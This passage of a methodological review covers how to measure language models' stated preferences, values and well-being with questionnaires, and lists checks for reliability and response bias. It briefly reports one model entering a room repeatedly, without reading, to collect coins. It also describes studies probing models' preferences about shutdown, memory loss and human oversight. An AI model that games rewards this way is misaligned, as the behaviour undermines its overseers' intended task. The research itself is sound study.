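On the questionnaire, the models' answers mostly shifted in the right direction but about three times too far, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations against 0.20 in people. Song and colleagues call the shifts in reply probabilities incoherent, but the results suggest that every persona moved a model's replies in a similar direction. Men differ from the overall average in roughly the opposite direction from women, and right-wing people from left-wing people. If all personas caused the same shift, the similarities for each such pair would be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. Any persona may make the model write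 differently, for example less formally, and that common shift would hide the differences between personas. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would remove it.

The questionnaire results are still a warning for anyone who uses personas to simulate a population, because a model can reproduce the stereotype of an 80-year-old on a values questionnaire without writing like an 80-year-old.

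### Letters in four rooms

Tagliabue and Dung (2025) provide the best evidence that models do what they say they prefer. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, they asked whether anyone could measure a model's wellbeing if it had any. They reasoned that what a model says it likes and what it chooses are more likely to reflect a real preference if the two agree.

Researchers first asked three Claude models from 2025 what they would like to talk about, using three differently worded prompts and collecting 100 replies to each. Another model extracted the main topics. Consciousness came up 80 times when Claude Sonnet 4 could "select anything" and 79 times when it had "complete freedom". Claude Opus 4 also favoured consciousness, along with understanding and creativity. Claude Sonnet 3.7 talked mostly about AI under one prompt, but divided its answers among creativity, language and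 AI under another.

Each model then explored a text-based environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters from users. One room had letters about the model's own favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism that belittled the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms for every session and began with a tour that previewed them. The model could then move around, read letters or wait, and it replied to whatever it read. Each model completed ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it could explore freely. In the second, it had 200 coins and paid 20 to enter the favourite room or 2 to enter the room with criticism. In the third, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room with criticism.

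The table gives the average percentage of letters that came from the favourite room, where equal interest in all four would give 25%.

| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 28 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 | 27 | 19 |

With nothing at stake, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly read more about the topics they had named. They also went first to the room containing those topics in 19 of 20 sessions. Sonnet 3.7, whose stated interests were the least settled, spread its reading almost evenly across topics. Tagliabue and Dung call the agreement between stated interests and choices a reliable correlation in the two newer models.

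They didn't test whether using the model's own topics mattered. Letters about consciousness may engage any Claude model, whatever preferences it stated beforehand. Giving Sonnet 4 the letters written for Sonnet 3.7 as well as those written for it would show whether the stated preference predicts anything beyond a general taste for open-ended conversation.

The results involving coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price should have pushed visits to the favourite room towards zero, so even a 25% share suggests a strong preference. But coins could only buy entry, and a model that had paid once could read as many letters as it liked. Opus 4 usually finished with well over half of its 200 coins, so the price hardly limited it. A model that didn't care about coins would have behaved much the same.

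Rewards had a bigger effect. Sonnet 3.7 read more letters in the room with criticism than in any other and collected an average of 1,150 coins per session, partly by walking in and out without reading. Sonnet 4 also switched to the room that paid best. Only Opus 4 still read slightly more in its favourite room, with 3.6 letters against 3.3. Stated preferences therefore predicted choices in two of the three models without other incentives, and in one of them when a meaningless reward favoured a different room.

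### A well-being scale under five distractions

In the same study, Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a questionnaire, and the results were much less steady. They adapted the Ryff scale for language models. It has 42 statements on autonomy, purpose in life and four other aspects of well-being, half of them reverse-keyed. Totals run from 42 to 294, with higher scores meaning greater well-being. They asked each item in a fresh conversation and repeated the whole scale 20 times per condition at a temperature of 0.7. Most commercial models refused to answer, so Tagliabue and Dung used the three Claude models and Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B.

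They then added requirements that shouldn't affect anyone's well-being. The model had to answer inside a code block, end every sentence with a mathematical symbol, put a flower emoji after every word, first judge whether a sad dialogue was fit for a newspaper, or pretend to dislike cats.

| Model | Plain | Code block | Symbols | Flowers | Dialogue | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 204 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 195 |
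| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | 191 | 172 | 175 | 202 | 198 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | 213 | 194 | – | 253 | 236 |
| Hermes 3 | 161 | 165 | 173 | 183 | 167 | 155 |

Sonnet 3.7 has no score for the flowers because it refused too many of the items. Its other scores differ by up to 59 points, more than the 49-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models under the plain prompt. Repeating one prompt would not have revealed this, because a Claude model's total typically varied by only 3 to 8 points between runs. The dialogue and the cats might affect an answer by changing the mood or the role, but a code block is not a good reason to rate a life as more meaningful.

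Tagliabue and Dung see some structure in the changes. Every distraction raised Opus 4's score, and nearly all clearly raised Sonnet 4's. The answers to related items also agreed within each condition. Tagliabue and Dung compare this to turning a radio dial, where a slight nudge brings in a different but complete station.

The test of agreement was lenient. A set of answers passed if, after recoding, the standard deviation across an area's seven items was below 2 in at least four of the six areas. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to everything would pass with a standard deviation of 0 and a total score of 168. A model that answered "a little agree" to everything would also pass, because recoding turns its answers into a mixture of 3s and 5s. The plain scores of Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes 3 are all within 10 points of 168. The test rules out random answers, which would almost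 never pass 20 times in a row.

Because the items are balanced, a growing tendency to agree would cancel out in the total, so it cannot explain the higher scores. The distractions may have made the models hedge less. Anthropic trained these models to express uncertainty about their own nature, and a model that is also formatting code may omit that caveat and choose a more positive answer than the midpoint. Counting how often each model chose the midpoint in each condition would test this.

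Nobody compared the well-being scores with behaviour, so the scale's failure and the stated preferences' success concern different things. The question of what a model would like to discuss is also much easier than whether its life has purpose, because the model discusses things all day.

### Why scores and behaviour disagree

Some disagreement is bound to come from measurement error. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the questionnaire and the task, a true correlation $\rho$ will appear as roughly

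$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

In the letter-writing task, variation between runs accounts for about a sixth of the variance in the models' average scores, which gives a reliability of about 0.83. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.5, random error in the two measures would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.39. Random error can't reverse a correlation, so the strong negative ones that Jung and colleagues found must have another cause, such as model size or a task that measures something else.

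The studies also made different comparisons. Jung and colleagues compared models with one another, while Tagliabue and Dung tested which of four rooms each model preferred. As with the neuroticism scores of similar models, a questionnaire can fail to compare models accurately and still give accurate results for a single model.

How closely the task resembles the question also matters. A question about a topic is much closer to a task that offers letters on that topic than the statement "Women are too easily offended" is to the adjectives in a reference letter. Scores might predict choices between listed options better than they predict spontaneous text simply because those choices share the questionnaire's format. Even that isn't guaranteed, since stated and revealed values were only weakly linked when models could answer neutrally.

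The remaining possibility is that models' questionnaire answers really do differ from their behavior in other tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Both measurements would then be accurate, because the model has learned to reject sexist statements and has also learned from millions of human texts how people tend to describe women. People, too, can sincerely oppose discrimination and still be harder on female applicants. To establish this in a model, a researcher would need to show that the gap persists with a word list that leaves out pronouns, in other kinds of writing, and among models of similar ability.

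## Checks to run before reading a score

A researcher can catch most of the problems described so far before interpreting a score. The order of the checks matters because no later result can be trusted if the code scores some items backwards, and because a researcher who chooses pass marks after seeing the answers can nearly always find marks that the model meets.

### One question in six forms

Much of the statistical approach comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which tested 28 models, all now outdated, on 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. About half the scenarios had a plainly better action, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them, and the rest did not.

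They asked each question in three ways: choose A or B, repeat the preferred action word for word, or say yes or no to preferring one action over the other. With both orders of the actions, that makes six forms. If $p_z(a)$ is the share of answers that favour action $a$ under form $z$, the model's overall choice is the average:

$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} p_z(a)$$

An average of 50% could come from a model that is undecided or from one that always picks the action listed first. Scherrer and colleagues calculated two more figures to tell these cases apart. *Consistency* is 1 minus a Jensen–Shannon measure of how far the answers to the six forms differ from their average. *Entropy* measures how mixed the answers are within each form. With two actions, both run from 0 to 1.

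| Respondent | Consistency | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the same action every time | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the first-listed action | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 1 |

A model that answers as if flipping a coin under every form of a question is perfectly consistent, so consistency means little without entropy. Scherrer and colleagues set thresholds of 0.6 for consistency and 0.7 for entropy, the latter being roughly an 80–20 split between two answers. The consistency threshold is fairly strict. A model that firmly gives one answer under five forms of a question and the opposite under the sixth scores 0.35 on that question.

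Several models were certain within each question form but inconsistent between forms. In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) warn that such a model may be responding to something other than the question's meaning. The method's weak point is its treatment of refusals. The researchers dropped invalid answers and entered 50% for any form that produced no valid ones, which makes a refusal look like indifference.

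### Ten steps in order

1. Write down the exact claim, what would count against it, and a pass mark for each check.
2. Test the scoring key on invented respondents whose scores are known.
3. Count refusals and unusable replies by model and by question format.
4. Ask each question several times in exactly the same form.
5. Change the order of the answer options.
6. Paraphrase the questions.
7. Reverse them. For choices between outcomes, make one outcome better or worse.
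8. Offer a neutral answer, and include some questions where it would plainly be wrong.
9. Compare the answers with those of a random respondent and of people.
10. Calculate the score.

A researcher can fix a failure at step 2, but a failure at a later step usually means dropping the claim or narrowing it, for example from single answers to an average over many items.

### Pass marks chosen in advance

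In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) tested whether eight models favour critically acclaimed films or box-office hits. They asked each model 20,000 times which of two films it preferred. They set three pass marks before the analysis.

| Check | Pass mark | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when a pair is repeated ten times | 0.95 | 0.959 to 1.000 |
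| Rank correlation between five separate runs | 0.80 | 0.831 to 0.925 |
| Rank correlation between three wordings | 0.80 | 0.843 to 0.884 |

The first mark was easy to reach if the two films stayed in the same order, because the models ran at temperature zero. The second is harder because Jee and Shaw shuffled the order of the films, so a model that always answered "A" would have produced an unrelated ranking in each run.

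A fourth wording asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience. Its rankings correlated at only about 0.26 to 0.31 with the others, as Jee and Shaw had expected. The finding that models favour acclaimed films therefore applies to what they "prefer" or "like", not to what they would recommend. None of the wordings asked which film the model liked *less*, so a model that habitually named the more prestigious title could have passed all three checks, though the low correlation for recommendations is some evidence against such a simple habit.

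A mark of 0.80 is a convention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes two better-grounded ways to set a limit on inconsistency. They were designed for human annotators but would work for models too. One is to ask repeatedly about cases so clear that any attentive respondent would agree, and to set the limit 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference between repeats. The other is to set the limit at or below the smallest difference that would change the decision.

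### A scoring key that ran backwards

Setting the analysis plan in advance doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested whether 37 models could stand in for 263 Lithuanian employees on a 68-item workplace survey with 13 reverse-keyed items. They locked their analysis before they called any model. But the first published version compared the human and model data directly, even though the answers to those 13 items were already reversed in the human file and not in the model file.

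The same researchers corrected this in October 2026 in *Probable but Not Valid*. On the item "I usually resist new ideas", people originally averaged 1.86 and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.97, which is almost the same. Reversing the item means subtracting the score from 6, which turns the human average into 4.14. Comparing that with the model's unreversed 1.97 makes the two seem to disagree strongly, but the model's reversed score is 4.03.

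Correcting the key raised the similarity to people for all 36 models that the researchers rescored. GPT-5.4 mini, first in the published ranking, fell to tenth. The researchers also found that their code had omitted one component from the total for a statistical baseline that uses no language model. In the first version, the best model had slightly outscored this baseline. After both corrections, the baseline scored 0.927 when fitted to the people it was compared with and 0.824 when fitted to other people, while the best model scored 0.813. The corrections strengthened the main conclusion, that models can't replace human respondents, but changed the ranking of the models.

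Scoring two invented respondents would show within minutes whether the code recodes reversed items. On a 1-to-5 questionnaire with half its items reversed, a respondent who answers 5 to every forward item and 1 to every reversed item should score 5, and one who answers 5 to everything should score 3. If the code doesn't recode the reversed items, the first will score 3 and the second 5.

### Refusals, repeats and option order

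Refusal rates depend on the format of the question as well as on the model, so a single overall rate would hide both effects. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations, in five question formats. GPT-5.6 Sol always gave usable answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63% of the time and refused 18% of the time. Across the models, 92% of answers were usable when the prompt described the intensity of an outcome in words, compared with 72% when it asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

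Repeating a question is the easiest check but often the least informative. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) had models grade how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. Repeated runs of the same setup agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but a score from one setup had a reliability of 0.74 when differences between prompts and models were counted as error. Adding runs improved reliability less than adding prompts or models did.

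GYROval, a benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, uses most of its test runs for repeats, though its design is otherwise unusually thorough. It has one scenario for each of the 224 combinations of seven topics, four roles and eight values, so researchers can see how each factor affects the scores. Each scenario offers two defensible actions, and a model's score is how often it picks the secular or "emancipative" one, where "emancipative" means favouring personal autonomy and equality.

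Seventeen of the 20 models answered every scenario 30 times at temperature zero. The answers barely varied, so each model's roughly 6,750 replies typically gave about as much information as 227 independent ones. The options always appeared in the same order, and the action that raises the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically.

A model that always chose the second option would therefore score about 91% on those scenarios. It would also rank near the top for almost every role, topic and language, so it would do very well on the benchmark's main test, whether models keep their rank order. No model in the study always chose the second option, but a weaker tendency to do so could still have shifted some scores. Didenko and colleagues had found no substantial order effect in a pilot whose details they didn't record, and they plan a rerun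 with the options swapped. They could have covered both orders without extra runs by doing fifteen of the thirty runs in each order.

### Which check catches which habit

The table covers five respondents who ignore the question's content. It assumes an agree–disagree scale with lettered options, and items with obvious answers, some at each end of the scale. The last column is for pairs of statements that sound equally desirable, with each pair shown in both orders.

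| Respondent | Repeat | Options reordered | Paraphrase | Item reversed | Obvious items | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | passes | **caught** | passes | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** |
| Always agrees | passes | passes | passes | **caught** | **caught** | no "agree" option |
| Random | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** |
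| Always neutral | passes | passes | passes | passes | **caught** | passes |
| Always admirable | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | **caught** |

Suppose a model answers 4, "agree", to every item on a five-point scale. It gives 4 to "I plan ahead", "I make plans in advance" and any other paraphrase, so its answers don't vary however many wordings the researcher tries, and each added paraphrase wrongly makes them look more reliable. A respondent who agrees with "I plan ahead" and reads "I rarely plan ahead" should answer 2 (6 − 4), but the model answers 4 again, and it is off by two points on every reversed item.

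Reversal also works on yes-or-no questions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how much evidence models need before they choose to act. All 16 models appeared cautious when asked the usual way. When the researchers reversed the question, for example by asking whether acting would be a mistake, four turned out to have a strong preference for the word "No" and almost no caution about the evidence.

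A respondent that always picks the neutral option passes the reversal check because the opposite of a neutral answer is also neutral. Only items with an obvious answer, such as a choice between saving one person and saving ten, can detect it. A respondent that answers at random can pass the check in the first column if the temperature is zero.

If a flattering profile disappears when the survey uses matched pairs, that is a reason to doubt it but doesn't prove faking, because matched pairs also make someone who really is admirable on every trait look average.

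### A random respondent and a human one

The score that random answers would get is a baseline for judging a model's score. If a model chooses between three films two at a time, two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Coin flips therefore produce cycles 25% of the time, while Jee and Shaw found them in 3.8% to 12.7% of cases. Didenko and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W averages 0.5 for two unrelated rankings and 0.25 for four, so a value that is strong evidence of agreement in one comparison can be no evidence in another.

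Comparing a model's answers with human answers shows whether a consistent model is also accurate, at least when its task is to predict what people will say. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its answers almost perfectly, but it predicted that 34% of respondents would deny that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

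One human sample isn't always enough to interpret a similarity score. When *Probable but Not Valid* compared a second group of 100 employees with the first, the second group scored lower on similarity than the best language models did. At that sample size, the score can separate bad imitations from good ones, but it can't rank the good ones against real people.

### An invented example, from raw answers to a decision

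The data in this example are made up. A researcher wants to claim that "Model M is cautious" and writes six statements, three of them reverse-keyed. The pass marks, set in advance, are:

- At least 90% of replies are usable.
- At least 90% of answers stay the same when repeated.
- Answers move by no more than 0.5 points on average when the options are reversed or the statement is paraphrased.
- The response bias is no larger than 0.5.
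- The score is further from the midpoint than 95% of random respondents would be.

In the table, 5 always means "strongly agree", whichever way round the options appeared.

| Statement | First run | Repeat | Options reversed | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I check facts before I answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I warn users about risks | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| I ask before doing something irreversible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
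| I answer before checking facts (reversed) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I leave out warnings about risks (reversed) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I do irreversible things without asking (reversed) | refused | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The model has passed every check so far. Twenty-three of the 24 replies (96%) are usable. All five answers that can be compared with the first run stay the same on repeat. Reversing the options changes two of the five by one point each, an average of 0.4 points across the five, and so does paraphrasing. The model chose the neutral answer only three times, so it isn't avoiding the questions by staying neutral.

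The forward statements average 4.25. The reversed ones, averaged statement by statement before recoding, come to 3.75. The mean of these two figures is 4.0, which is 1.0 above the midpoint of 3, so the response bias is twice the permitted size. Half their difference is 0.25, which, added to the midpoint, gives a caution score of 3.25. Random answers to all 23 questions would put the score at least 0.25 from the midpoint about 40% of the time. To pass, the score would have to be about 0.58 away.

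The researcher should withhold the score and report the bias instead, because Model M agreed both with statements that it was cautious and with statements that it wasn't. The forward statements alone would have given a perfectly repeatable score of 4.25. If the reversed statements had averaged 1.75, the bias would have been 0, and the researcher could have reported the score of 4.25 as a result for this questionnaire.

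### How much of a score comes from the model

Passing or failing each check doesn't show how much each source of variation matters. Researchers can estimate this with *generalisability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. They ask several models the same items in several wordings and formats, a few times each, then divide up the variance in the answers by source. Differences between models are evidence about the models if they persist when the wording and format change, but those that appear under only one format are due to the combination of model and format.

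Hung did this with question formats in August 2026. The study collected 11,528 responses, of which 11,400 had scores. One format was a plain choice between two outcomes, and another asked the model to predict that choice. Two offered the model points at a rising cost, described in numbers or in words, and recorded where it stopped. The last asked for an exchange rate. Because these scores have different units, Hung standardised them for each model and format. The shares of variance were:

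| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: a ranking shared by all models and formats | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Format and outcome: a ranking that depends on the format | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome: a model's own ranking, whatever the format | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model, format and outcome: a model's own ranking under one format | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

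The headline figure is the share of model-specific variation that depends on the format:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{mfo}}{\sigma^2_{mo}+\sigma^2_{mfo}} = \frac{0.1963}{0.0279+0.1963} = 87.6\%$$

The subscripts stand for model, format and outcome. Noise alone would produce a figure above zero, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format had no effect. The figure averaged 28% across these simulations, with a maximum of 44%.

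The same variances show how well a study with $n_f$ formats and $n_r$ runs would measure what is distinctive about a model:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mfo}}{n_f}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_f\,n_r}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between runs. $G$ is 0.05 for one format and one run, and 0.35 for Hung's five formats and five runs. Doubling the runs raises $G$ only to 0.38, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individuals, would take about 38 formats.

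These figures describe differences between models, and the five models in the analysis ranked the outcomes similarly, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95. Someone who only wants to know how one model ranks the outcomes can also count the ranking that the models share. Moving the outcome variance to the numerator and counting the format–outcome variance as error gives a reliability of about 0.65 for the same five formats and five runs. Reaching 0.80 would then take 11 formats, which is still more than anyone has used but far fewer than 38.

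The formats also may not measure the same thing. How many points a model gives up to avoid shutdown is a different question from whether it prefers shutdown to repetitive work. The plain choice and the predicted choice correlated at 0.99, so they hardly count as two formats. The plain choice correlated at −0.29 with the format that describes in words what the model would give up. Hung had to write part of that format and can't fully rule out that its scores are reversed. The headline share stays above 81% when any one format is left out, so an error in that format wouldn't overturn the result.

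$G$ was much higher than average for some outcomes. It was 0.89 for whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, but zero for deleting the model's weights, keeping its memory, reducing its computing power and letting it leave distressing conversations. A zero means that the study found no stable differences between the models. This would happen if they all felt equally strongly, so a zero doesn't show that they are indifferent.

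Hung kept the wording fixed within each format, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from that of format. It also left out free text, where the gap may be larger. *STONIC* (2026) compared value profiles from a questionnaire with profiles from what the same models wrote about concrete situations, and the correlation was 0.04 across 14 models. It therefore reports a separate profile for each format. GLM-4.7, for instance, put stimulation first when it rated options, self-direction when it chose between them and security when it wrote freely, so an average of the three profiles wouldn't describe its behaviour in any format.

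### What the checks cost and what they can't establish

Running these checks costs little. Forty statements in two option orders, three wordings and three runs come to 720 calls per model, and adding a version without a neutral answer doubles that. Hung's study ran in 102 minutes. For *Probable but Not Valid*, running 11 new models, with 100 simulated employees each, cost $15.05. The main expense is human work, such as writing reversals that people accept as real opposites, checking translations and recruiting a comparison sample. Each new factor multiplies the number of calls, so once a few repeats agree, the money is better spent on another wording or format than on more repeats.

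If a model passes every check, its answers depend on the content of the questions and are stable across the versions tested. The checks would not detect a bias common to all those versions. They also would not detect a rule the model learned in training for answering questions of this kind, because such a rule responds to content and can be stable. Behavioural tests are needed to show whether the model acts on its answers.

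The result also applies only to the model version tested. *Probable but Not Valid* compared successive releases in ten product lines. The newest release imitated human respondents measurably worse than an earlier one in five lines, and measurably better in none. A provider can replace a model at any time without changing its name, and the checks then have to be run again.
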